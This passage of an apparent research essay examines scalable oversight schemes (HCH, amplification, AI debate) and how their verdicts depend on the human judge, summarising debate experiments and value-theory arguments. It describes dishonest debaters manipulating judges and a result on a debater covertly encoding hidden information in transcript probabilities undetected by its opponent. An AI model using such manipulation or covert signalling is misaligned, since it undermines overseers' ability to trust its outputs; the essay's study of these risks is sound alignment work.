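The commenter thought an experienced mathematician could get to Pell's equation within a minute and would think of continued fractions immediately. The commenter also mentions Ramanujan's remark that 1,729 is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways. According to Bruce Berndt, who proved the theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, Ramanujan had written this down years earlier. If that is typical, an ordinary Hugh lacks thousands of hours of practice rather than some unexplained power, but a tree of people with a day each lacks that practice too.

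Another commenter expected HCH to reverse-engineer the theorem-prover and copy its way of reasoning. Christiano had assumed that this would take little extra computation. If HCH could simulate a computation with N calls, then kN calls, for some small k, should be enough to extract any knowledge the computation contains. The commenter replied that untangling an opaque algorithm might require new theory, and that the number of calls needed could grow much faster than N. If N is a million and k is 10, HCH would need ten million calls, but it would need a trillion if the number grew with the square of N. A weaker option is to treat any computation that HCH can't understand within kN calls as suspect. This is safer, but it would also reject the theorem-prover's correct results.

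Harth's essay *Intuition* responds to a version of the objection that Shah made on a podcast. Harth argues that all thinking hides most of its steps, and that we call it intuition when we can't explain the result afterwards. He describes a mind as a library of *primitives*, operations that feel like a single step to the person doing them, such as catching a ball for most people or recognizing a promising position for a chess master.

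No tree can break a primitive into smaller steps, so Hugh must either learn the primitives he needs or manage without them. People mostly learn them from many examples, which may take years. A developer can start with an expert, but Harth thinks the tree couldn't add much to the expert's library of primitives. Choosing the human therefore also means choosing a set of one-step judgments, and two experts in the same subject may not share them.

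### Whole problems and two-word messages

How much of this knowledge the human can use depends on how much of the problem he sees. In *high-bandwidth oversight*, each copy of him gets a full question in ordinary language, with any relevant material, and has between fifteen minutes and a day to look at it. In *low-bandwidth oversight*, a copy can read only messages from a fixed and fairly small set, though it can pass longer material to other copies.

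The restriction is meant for security, since a manipulative message could corrupt one copy and then spread to others. If the set of possible messages is small enough, a developer could check every one in advance. Christiano has speculated that 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and 10³⁰ probably wouldn't. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 10⁸ covers every two-word message, and 10³⁰ covers messages of seven or eight words.

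If Hugh sees only two words at a time, a developer could record his response to every possible message and replace him with a table of those responses. His knowledge then affects the verdict only through how he responds to those short messages. Many people can reliably tell photographs of two similar faces apart without knowing how they do it. A high-bandwidth Hugh can use that ability by looking at the photograph, but a low-bandwidth tree never shows anyone the whole face, so somebody would have to find an explicit rule for telling the faces apart. The two trees could easily give different answers even though Hugh is the same person in both.

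One defence of low-bandwidth oversight is that explicit reasoning is generally better than intuition when people, on reflection, prefer it. Wei Dai agreed, but pointed out that a low-bandwidth tree forces people to reason explicitly even when they don't think it is better. He also warned against picturing the result as a very large group of people thinking normally.

He suggested a hybrid in which a high-bandwidth tree designs the method that a low-bandwidth tree follows. An attack on the first tree might still affect the design. One reply was that a tree of 10¹⁵ copies might be large enough to produce a good design and yet be unlikely to encounter an attack, even if a tree of 10²⁰ copies probably would encounter one.

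### Supplying the missing background

Christiano's proposal for *learning the prior* tries to give the human the benefit of data that no human could read. A *prior* is the set of probabilities that someone assigns before seeing the evidence. A developer could train a model directly on the data, but the model might then apply what it learned to new cases in ways that no sensible person would. Instead, the developer searches for a set of background notes, z, that makes the following score as high as possible:

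log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z).

P stands for Hugh's probabilities, and the data consist of questions xᵢ with known answers yᵢ. The first term measures how plausible Hugh finds the notes before he sees any data. The second measures how well he can predict the known answers using the notes. Hugh then uses the best notes z that the search finds to answer new questions, and a model learns to imitate him.

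For example, suppose that in a winter's railway records, every late train was red and ran in snow, and every punctual train was blue and ran in clear weather. The notes "snow delays trains" and "red trains run late" predict these records equally well, so the second term is the same for both. If Hugh thinks snow is 99 times as plausible an explanation as color, he picks the first note and predicts that a red train in July will be on time. If he knows that the railway paints its oldest engines red, he may pick the second and predict that the train will be late.

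The data can rule out notes that fit badly, but the choice between notes that fit equally well depends on Hugh's starting knowledge. He also has to work out what the notes imply for a new case. If the notes are longer than he can read, he needs amplification or debate to use them, and the result depends on how those procedures split up the notes.

### A judge who sees only what the debaters reveal

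Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a simple model of debate in which the judge's prior appears explicitly. It generalizes the experiment with handwritten digits, where the debaters revealed pixels to a judge. In *feature debate*, the world is a long list of features, such as pixels, and a question asks for some number between 0 and 1 that depends on them. The debate has these rules:

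1. Both debaters see all the features. Each states an answer at the same time as the other.
2. They take turns revealing one feature each, for N turns per debater. They can't lie about a feature, because the judge could check it.
3. The judge starts from a prior over possible worlds, updates it correctly on the revealed features, and works out the expected answer.
4. Each debater scores more the closer their answer is to the judge's estimate and the further away their opponent's is.

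If the answer depends on at most N features and each debater has N turns, either debater can reveal all of the features alone, so ideal play leads to the truth. With fewer turns, ideal play may not lead to the truth.

Suppose a building has ten fire doors, all of which work, and the question is whether they all do. Each debater has three turns. Alice, who argues for yes, shows the judge three working doors. Bob talks about the carpets. If the judge initially thought that each door had an independent 50% chance of working, he now puts the chance that all ten work at 0.5⁷, or 0.8%. Ideal debaters foresee this, so both give 0.8% as their answer from the start. Other priors give very different results:

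| Judge's initial chance that a given door works | Verdict after three turns each | Verdict after ten turns each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 100% |
| 90% | 48% | 100% |
| 99% | 93% | 100% |

Kovařík and Carey mostly assume that the judge's prior matches the real frequency of each kind of world, and they suggest studying biased priors in later work. The table shows that even a reasonable prior can affect the answer, since nobody can tell from one building how often fire doors fail.

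The judge in this model also updates only on what the debaters reveal and ignores why they chose to reveal it. Bob could have won by showing a single broken door, so his talk of carpets suggests that no door is broken. A human judge who understood this might reach the right answer after three turns. The judge in the digit experiment had a similar limitation, since it had learned from random pixels, but the debaters did not choose pixels at random.

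Now suppose the question is whether the number of broken doors is odd. With a 50% prior for each door, the judge's estimate stays at 50% until he has seen the last door, so both debaters answer 50% whatever the truth. If the judge thinks that only 1% of doors are broken, but all ten are, then after every turn he is confident that he has seen the last broken one. Whoever speaks last can leave him more than 90% sure of either answer by choosing whether to show another broken door or something irrelevant.

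This suggests a test that doesn't require knowing the truth. If swapping the speakers' order changes their scores a lot, the scores probably don't reflect the truth. The test detects this failure in the judge who keeps changing his mind, but not in the first example, where the verdict is 0.8% whoever goes first.

A debater can also waste the opponent's turns. Kovařík and Carey construct questions with an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely remedy. The judge has no reason to think about either until a dishonest debater reveals the problem. The honest debater then has to spend one or more turns on the remedy.

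The effect of the judge's prior is simplest when the features are independent pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no question, because each feature then multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed amount. Suppose the strongest arguments for yes that fit into the debate multiply the odds of yes by 12, and the strongest arguments for no divide them by 3, for a net factor of 4. A judge who started at even odds ends at 80% for yes, while one who started at 1 to 9 ends at 31%. More turns won't necessarily bring them together, because their odds still differ by a factor of 9 after they have heard all the evidence, unless that evidence is conclusive.

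Ideal play can mislead either of these judges if one side has a few strong arguments and the other has many weak ones. Suppose three arguments for yes each multiply the odds by 4, and thirty arguments for no each divide them by 1.3. In a debate where each side gets three turns, a judge who starts at even odds ends at about 29 to 1 for yes. If he heard all 33 arguments, he would end at about 41 to 1 for no.

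### Judges who haven't read the story

Several experiments with people use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The debaters can read the passage and the judge can't, so researchers can easily control the difference in knowledge. In one of the earliest, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people one argument for a correct answer and one for an incorrect answer. The arguments didn't make people more accurate, although selected extracts from the passage did. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counterarguments and again found no benefit.

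In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let the judge ask questions and decide when to end the debate. The debates were about science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and the software marked real quotations so that the judge could trust them. Most of the debaters and judges were university students with competitive debating experience.

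The baseline was *consultancy*, in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. The debaters and consultants were either people or GPT-4, and the judges were all people.

| Who argues | Format | Sessions | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% |
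| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% |

The ten-point difference between the formats with human experts was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04). The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%, because some questions were faulty or ambiguous.

With GPT-4, judges' accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two formats, partly because GPT-4 argued poorly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 60% of the time when a human consultant did. GPT-4 also quoted far less new material from the story than humans did. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so these figures are weak evidence of what a current model could do as a dishonest consultant.

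Accuracy varied widely between judges. The best two were right in all 36 human debates they judged, and everyone in the top half scored at least 90%, so the rest must have pulled the average down to 84%. We would expect this variation if the verdict depends on the person judging, but the judges also saw different questions and debaters, which could explain some of it.

Michael and colleagues also examined the roughly 24 human debates in which the judge was wrong. In 46% of them, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument, and in 29% the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition the judge already held. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other's opening statement.

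The design minimized the influence of the judges' starting opinions. Because the stories were fiction, judges couldn't know the answers beforehand, and in 91% of the debates the judge's starting confidence was between 45% and 55%. Michael and colleagues say they tested neither judges with strong views nor political and ethical questions.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had judges with strong views assess disputed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Some judges had mainstream beliefs on the topic and others were sceptical. Debate between two AI advisers made both groups more accurate than a single adviser did, but it helped the mainstream group more.

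### When the judge knows as much as the debaters

Later experiments replaced the human judge with a language model, which made larger comparisons possible. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models debate QuALITY questions in front of judges who couldn't see the passage. Model judges were 76% accurate and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael found that training a model to win debates made judges more accurate, but found no such effect from training a consultant to persuade the judge.

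Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, added tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to argue for. But debate clearly beat a judge answering alone only on questions about passages the judge couldn't read. Results on the other tasks were mixed.

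One likely reason is that a debate can give a judge both facts and reasoning about facts the judge already has. A judge who hasn't read a story can do little better than guess, so even a few trustworthy quotations are a big improvement. Parrish and colleagues' result with extracts fits this explanation. A judge who already has the whole mathematics problem gains only arguments from the debate, and a weak model may not be able to tell good arguments from bad ones. A debater may also talk it out of a right answer it started with.

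The large gains on QuALITY are therefore mainly evidence about judges who lack information. An overseer of a very capable AI system may have all the data but lack the skill to interpret it, a situation closer to the tasks with mixed results. In the experiments on scientific and technological discoveries from 2026, debate helped people but not weaker models, which suggests that the choice of judge also matters.

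### True evidence that steers the judge

Even when a debate settles the disputed claim correctly, it may change what the judge believes about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice, one of the debaters, can prove that it is unsafe with evidence chosen to also suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage.

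For example, suppose the bridge has six serious defects, and any three are enough to prove it is unsafe. Three are patches of rust, each twice as likely if the owner neglected maintenance. The other three are design faults, each half as likely in that case. A judge who starts out 50% confident that the owner neglected maintenance ends at 89% if Alice presents the rust, and at 11% if she presents the design faults. If he saw all six defects, he would stay at 50%.

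Bob is unlikely to correct the impression, because he is arguing that the bridge is safe and mentioning three more defects would hurt his case. A judge who had already read the full inspection report wouldn't be misled, and neither would Hugh if he asked his copies for a complete list of defects. HCH and debate can therefore produce the same verdict, that the bridge is unsafe, but leave the same person with different views about who should pay for the repairs.

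Holland and colleagues prove a related result for doubly-efficient debates in which Alice states a probability for each step of a computation. Alice can put information about a hidden fact into the transcript by raising each probability by Δ if the fact is true and lowering it by Δ if it is false. If Δ is small enough, an honest Bob can't distinguish the change from ordinary sampling error, and Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the computation's chance of returning "yes". Over T steps, the information in the transcript grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, up to a limit set by the initial uncertainty about the fact.

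For the least sensitive computations the theorem covers, Δ must stay below about 0.04 percentage points. Alice would then need several million steps to reveal much, ignoring constant factors. The theorem also measures only how much an observer could work out from the transcript. It doesn't show that a human judge would notice the pattern, or that the judge's beliefs would become less accurate. The bridge example makes a more persuasive case than the theorem that honest debaters can steer a judge, but it is hypothetical.

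Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob object to a persistent drift as well as to a single wrong probability. If he can point to the average error over the last 10,000 steps, he can detect a shift about 100 times smaller than he could in one step. Alice wins less than 1% of the time when the shift is larger than that, but still wins at least 60% of the time when there is no shift and her claim is true. Such an objection takes the judge more work to check. The check also depends on Alice's numbers being slightly wrong, so it wouldn't help with the bridge, where every defect she mentions is real.

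## When there is no correct answer apart from the procedure

The same person can reach different verdicts depending on how someone splits up the question, what the person knows at the start, and which evidence a debater shows. How much this matters depends on how a developer uses the idealized verdict. It can serve as *evidence* about a fact that doesn't depend on the procedure, such as the number of primes below 16, or as the *definition* of the right answer, which is then whatever the procedure would return.

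If two procedures each define the correct answer, neither can be wrong, so when they disagree, the standard isn't fixed until someone chooses one of them. Their disagreement would mean that at least one was wrong if they were instead evidence of a correct answer that didn't depend on them.

### Why an ideal procedure would have authority

In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) discusses an argument by the philosopher David Enoch that challenges definitions of this kind. Someone who wants to know the time has a reason to keep their watch charged, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a dying battery couldn't make it wrong. Similarly, someone counting primes has a reason to give Hugh more copies, because they make him more likely to find the right number. But if Hugh's verdict defines how much future people matter, it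 is unclear why a verdict from a million copies would be a better definition than one from Hugh alone.

Sobel defends theories on which what is good for a person depends on what they would want if they were well informed. He thinks information matters because it gives the person an accurate idea of what each option would be like. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, but might still benefit from eating it. Sobel compares this to a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream, in which they would clean their palate between flavours and taste them in different orders. Only the person's own response makes a flavour their favourite, but some ways of testing it are clearly better than others.

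This is a good reason to give Hugh facts he lacks, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to give him fifteen minutes or a day, or which two options to have him compare first. The ice-cream test suggests that the developer could find out whether such choices matter by varying them. If the taster always prefers whichever flavour comes last, changing the order will show that the taster has no favourite. The traveller with circular preferences has the same problem, and trying every order of comparison would expose it.

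According to Sobel, Enoch concedes that his objection doesn't apply to people who openly propose to replace the ordinary idea of value with a clearer one. Defining the right answer as HCH's verdict looks like such a proposal, so we can ask whether it is a good replacement.

### Primes, a drug and future people

Suppose HCH returns 25 for the number of primes below 100, and a debate returns 24. The correct number is 25, which anyone can confirm by listing the primes. For a much larger bound, perhaps nobody could check, but we would still know that at least one of two different answers was wrong.

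Whether a drug is safe is partly a question of fact. Suppose the drug prevents migraines but sometimes damages the liver. If HCH puts the risk of serious damage at 1 in 10,000 and the debate puts it at 1 in 1,000, they can't both be right, and a large enough trial would show which is closer. More copies of Hugh can't replace the trial, because thinking doesn't produce data about patients. So an idealized verdict can be wrong about the drug even with unlimited computation.

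Now suppose both procedures put the risk at 1 in 5,000, but HCH returns "safe" and the debate returns "unsafe". The disagreement is then about how much liver damage is worth accepting to prevent migraines, which no trial can measure. A regulator could make safety a factual matter by setting a limit of, say, 1 in 2,000, but would first have to decide how much risk to accept. A developer who sees only "safe" and "unsafe" can't tell whether the disagreement is about the risk or the limit, so it makes sense to ask about each separately.

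The question of how to weigh present people against future people may have no factual part. Suppose a government can save 1,000 lives now or 3,000 lives in a hundred years, and everyone accepts these numbers. In one tree, each copy of Hugh considers whether a death counts for slightly less if it happens a year later, and answers that it counts for 2% less. Compounded over a century, this makes a future life count for about 13% of a present one. The 3,000 later lives then count as much as 398 present ones, and the verdict is to save the 1,000. In another tree, Hugh considers the whole century at once. He finds it monstrous to count a person for less than half because of their date of birth, so the later lives count as at least 1,500 present ones, and the verdict is to save the 3,000.

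Both trees use the same Hugh, and nobody has made a mistake about the facts. His answers are inconsistent, but we can't work out from logic alone which of them he should give up.

A person who believes in objective moral facts would say that at least one of the two trees gave a wrong verdict. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* distinguishes actions that humans consider good from actions that are good in some objective and universal sense, and notes that people debate whether any of the second kind exist. If any do, the verdicts are evidence about them, as with the primes. But there is no agreed list of moral answers to test the procedures on, so the developer would know that something had gone wrong but not where.

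Even without objective moral facts, Hugh might have a settled view that one of the trees failed to bring out. Armstrong (2019), in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, doubts that human values are generally so definite. He calls them underdefined and changeable, and says we need some procedure to establish what they are. The procedure could extract the values that stay constant, combine contradictory values into a whole, or extrapolate from what people value now. A reply in the comments adds that people often have no basic values on a subject until someone presents the problem. They then form values that can depend on the wording, and stick to them. The reply's example is a question about Soviet and American journalists visiting each other's countries. In the well-known survey, Americans were more willing to admit Soviet reporters if they were first asked whether the Soviet Union should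 admit American ones.

If Hugh forms his view of future people in this way, each tree creates a value that he didn't have before.

### HCH as enlightened judgment

Christiano offered HCH as the best precise definition of enlightened judgment he knew, despite its problems. This is a modest claim, because even the best precise definition available can pick out the wrong thing. HCH may also not be precise, since its equation may have several solutions.

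The researcher Adam Shimi thinks that arguments about HCH are often confusing because people read it in three ways:

- As a *philosophical abstraction*, HCH tries to capture what people mean by enlightened judgment. We should judge it by how simply it fits their intuitions about clear cases.
- As an *intermediate alignment scheme*, HCH is a target that developers try to approximate. This reading takes for granted that HCH is what we want, and asks how closely and how cheaply a real system could match it. Ought's experiments belong here.
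- As a *model of computation*, HCH is a machine with a human, or a program standing in for one, as its basic component. This reading asks which problems the machine could solve.

Most arguments that HCH and debate are alike use the third reading. They compare classes of problems such as PSPACE and treat the human as an efficient program. But a developer who uses HCH to define the goals an AI system should have needs it to succeed on the first reading, and equal computing power doesn't establish that.

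Shimi points out that we can't test HCH as we would test a scientific explanation, because the world contains no enlightened judgments to compare it with. We can only check it against intuitions, such as that an enlightened judgment should draw on many perspectives and shouldn't change without new information. HCH fits the first intuition well, but it fits the second badly if Hugh's verdict about future people depends on whether his copies consider one year or a hundred.

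Another intuition is that an enlightened answer to a question should answer that question. Shimi discusses an argument by Joe Collman that this conflicts with wanting the human to be good. Suppose someone asks which of two transit systems is better, and Hugh cares above all about doing what is best for the world. If he could send back a cure for a type of cancer instead, he might well do so. The cure would be far more valuable than the transit advice, but it would be strange to define it as the correct answer to the transit question.

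People often describe HCH as what a person would conclude after thinking for a very long time, which would make its authority easier to understand. Several researchers have questioned this description, since nothing in the definition makes a tree of short-lived copies work like one long-lived mind. One defence is that the comparison doesn't have to be literally true, as long as a large team of non-experts could be as capable as an expert. That may be enough when HCH serves as evidence, since a capable team will get more facts right, but it isn't enough when HCH defines the correct answer, because two equally capable people can want different things.

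Demski was unsure about HCH as a standard. His exchange with Shah under *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* shows that a "correct" answer might mean one that is true, one that HCH would give, or one with an honest argument that would convince a human. Demski objected to treating these as the same, because an answer can meet one standard and fail another. For the migraine drug, the true risk might be 1 in 3,000, HCH might return 1 in 5,000, and there might be no argument that would convince anyone of either figure.

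Shah offered two more definitions. The first is the answer we would want from an AI system if we knew everything it knows. The second is what humans would justifiably believe after a lot of time to reflect. He noted that these differ for things that a system knows but can't justify to people. For a question of value, the second definition also needs an account of when a belief counts as justified, and HCH and debate are competing accounts of that.

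### Whether approval is the right target

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, argues that RLHF, amplification and debate all reward claims for being convincing and palatable to humans rather than for being true. RLHF favours whatever makes people press the approve button. In amplification, information survives only if people pass it on. In debate, the agents try to manipulate the human from the start. He concludes that a proposal doesn't solve the alignment problem if it depends on humans coming to behave rationally.

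This objection is strongest when there is a truth the human could miss. Someone who uses HCH as a definition could reply that Hugh's verdict on future people can't be convincing but false. But Steiner could respond that people don't normally want an AI system to do whatever a skilled persuader could make them approve. The reply works only if the procedure excludes that kind of persuasion, which requires judging which influences on Hugh are legitimate.

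In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad distinguish the technical problem of making AI systems act on an intended set of values from the normative problem of choosing those values. Technical proposals often assume that the values should be human preferences, but Dale and Saad think some of this agreement is only verbal, because people use the phrase "human preferences" flexibly and often leave its meaning to intuition. Two developers could both say that their system follows Hugh's preferences, even if one means HCH's verdict and the other means the outcome of a debate.

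A commenter asked Steiner how a system trained on approval could end up killing everyone, since any half-reasonable supervisor would penalize that. The commenter assumed that the system couldn't seize control of its own rewards, and expected people to fix the remaining problems over time, as they do elsewhere. Steiner wants training to reward the best actions, not just ones that avoid extinction. The two were partly answering different questions. A flawed verdict may be good enough for a system that people can still correct, but it is much more dangerous as a permanent definition of the system's goal.

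### Whether every bad outcome can be explained

Demski's argument from defeaters doesn't rely on HCH, but it assumes that somebody could always explain to the human why a bad enough outcome is bad. Armstrong argued for this assumption in two stages.

Armstrong first considers a reason to reject the assumption. Only finitely many things can be described to a person, and fewer still without changing the person's values. A powerful AI system could presumably build a world that is terrible in ways too complex to describe under these limits. He then asks whether a trustworthy AI system could at least *summarize* what is wrong. Human values come from humans by some procedure, so the system could name the value that the world violates and the part of the procedure that produced it. If even this were impossible, Armstrong finds it hard to see how the world could violate our values at all.

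This seems convincing once we have a procedure for establishing our values. But it assumes we already have that procedure, so it can't help us choose one. Armstrong adds that without a single agreed way of formalizing our values, the system could list which plausible formalizations imply that the world is terrible and which don't. For the choice between 1,000 lives now and 3,000 later, this list would just restate the disagreement between the two trees.

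One commenter raised another doubt by comparing bad worlds to mathematical truths that have no proof, and to bad works of art that a person can recognize but can't explain. Steiner is more confident than Armstrong. He thinks that if a world still seems fine after careful inspection with the best tools, there is a limit to how bad it can be, because a preference that can't influence our choices is a weak one. Similarly, he expects good futures to be good for reasons he could understand with enough help. But this view rules out by assumption any value that people can't appreciate, however much help they get.

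Even if every bad outcome has an explanation, the human may never hear it. A commenter on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* pointed out that people may ask a system how much a policy improves some measure, without asking whether to adopt the policy. The debaters could answer correctly without mentioning an unacceptable side effect, unless the rules reward them for challenging the question.

Another commenter imagined a person with a popular-science understanding of quantum mechanics who spends a week with two superintelligent tutors before a mathematical test. One tutor wants a high score and the other a low one, and the person doesn't know which is which. The commenter expected a poor score because well-chosen half-truths would disrupt the person's fragile understanding, even though correct explanations were available all week.

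The assumption also covers only outcomes that are bad enough. Saving 1,000 people now and saving 3,000 people later are both defensible, so a debate that reliably excluded every disaster could still return either verdict. Demski described his aim as more about avoiding mistakes than getting the best possible answer. For that aim, HCH and debate need to reject the same disasters but can disagree about everything else.

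### What to do when procedures disagree

A cautious developer could act only on verdicts that several procedures share. This works best for ruling out options. One philosopher who has studied idealized-self theories of value expects different idealized versions of a person to want different things, but thinks very few would want to fill the universe with helium or spend their lives eating bricks. We can be fairly confident that those choices would be mistakes without deciding which version has authority.

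Requiring the procedures to agree leaves the developer with no answer to the contested questions, and adding procedures tends to leave more questions unanswered. Suppose that each yes-or-no question of value has a usual verdict, and each procedure independently departs from it 10% of the time. Five procedures would then all give the usual verdict on about 59% of the questions, and twenty would do so on only about 12%. Real procedures would agree more often if they used the same Hugh, but some of that agreement would come from his prejudices. The developer also has to decide which procedures to include, since a single absurd one can block every verdict. Doing nothing is also not neutral if people will die while the system waits for agreement.

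The developer could instead choose one procedure by a further judgment, but would then need a way to make that judgment. Suppose the developer asks both HCH and debate which of the two to use. If both return "debate", the developer has an answer, but only because these were the two procedures consulted. If each returns its own name, the developer has made no progress. If each returns the other's name, following either verdict means rejecting the procedure that produced it. A third procedure could break the tie, but choosing it would also need justification, and so on without end.

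Requiring that Hugh approve of the procedure after going through it doesn't stop the regress, because almost any procedure can pass that test. If a procedure brainwashed him into caring only about paperclips, he would approve of it because he would believe it had shown him how important paperclips are. Setting a larger budget doesn't help either. If the standard is what ten copies of Hugh would conclude in a thousand years, someone can ask why it isn't what a hundred copies would conclude in a million years.

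One way to stop is to choose the procedure that performs best on questions with known answers. Barnes and Christiano could improve their debate rules because they knew the answers to their physics problems and could see when a dishonest debater was winning. Such tests help us reject procedures. If debaters can talk a judge into a false answer about an iceberg, they can probably also manipulate the judge's view of future people. But a good record in physics is weaker evidence that a procedure deserves to *define* values. For example, scientists may prefer simple theories because the truth is often simple, but that gives us no reason to prefer simple values if there is no independent truth about values.

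Sobel's defence of informed desires provides another partial test, which is to prefer the procedure that gives Hugh the more accurate picture of his options. This test would favour a tree that listed every defect in a bridge over a debate that showed him only the rust. It can't distinguish between two trees that give him the same facts in a different order. The developer then has to choose one without further justification, and should probably say so openly.

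The remaining possibility is to let the human choose. Hugh could read both verdicts on the 1,000 and 3,000 lives, and the questions that led to them, and notice that 2% a year adds up to more than he would accept over a century. The philosopher who wrote about idealized selves favours something like this, treating them as advisers whose advice a person is free to reject, even if they all agree. HCH and debate then don't need to give the same verdict, and Hugh can learn from a disagreement between them that he has a choice to make.

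But the procedures were supposed to help because Hugh's judgment is limited. He may favour the verdict he read last or the one with the better argument, or just choose badly, and he has no time to choose for a system that makes thousands of decisions a minute. In the discussion of *decoupling deliberation from competition*, one commenter considered the value humanity could lose through bad deliberation about as important as AI alignment, and guessed that the problem gets ten to a hundred times less investment. The commenter was considerably more optimistic than the person they were answering, but agreed that such problems are surprisingly neglected.

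Keeping the human in charge also makes it possible to correct a bad choice later, which a fixed definition doesn't. A city can extend or rebuild a transit system, but if Hugh chooses the later lives, changing his mind afterward won't help the 1,000 people who die. The 3,000 people in the next century can't take part in the decision at all.
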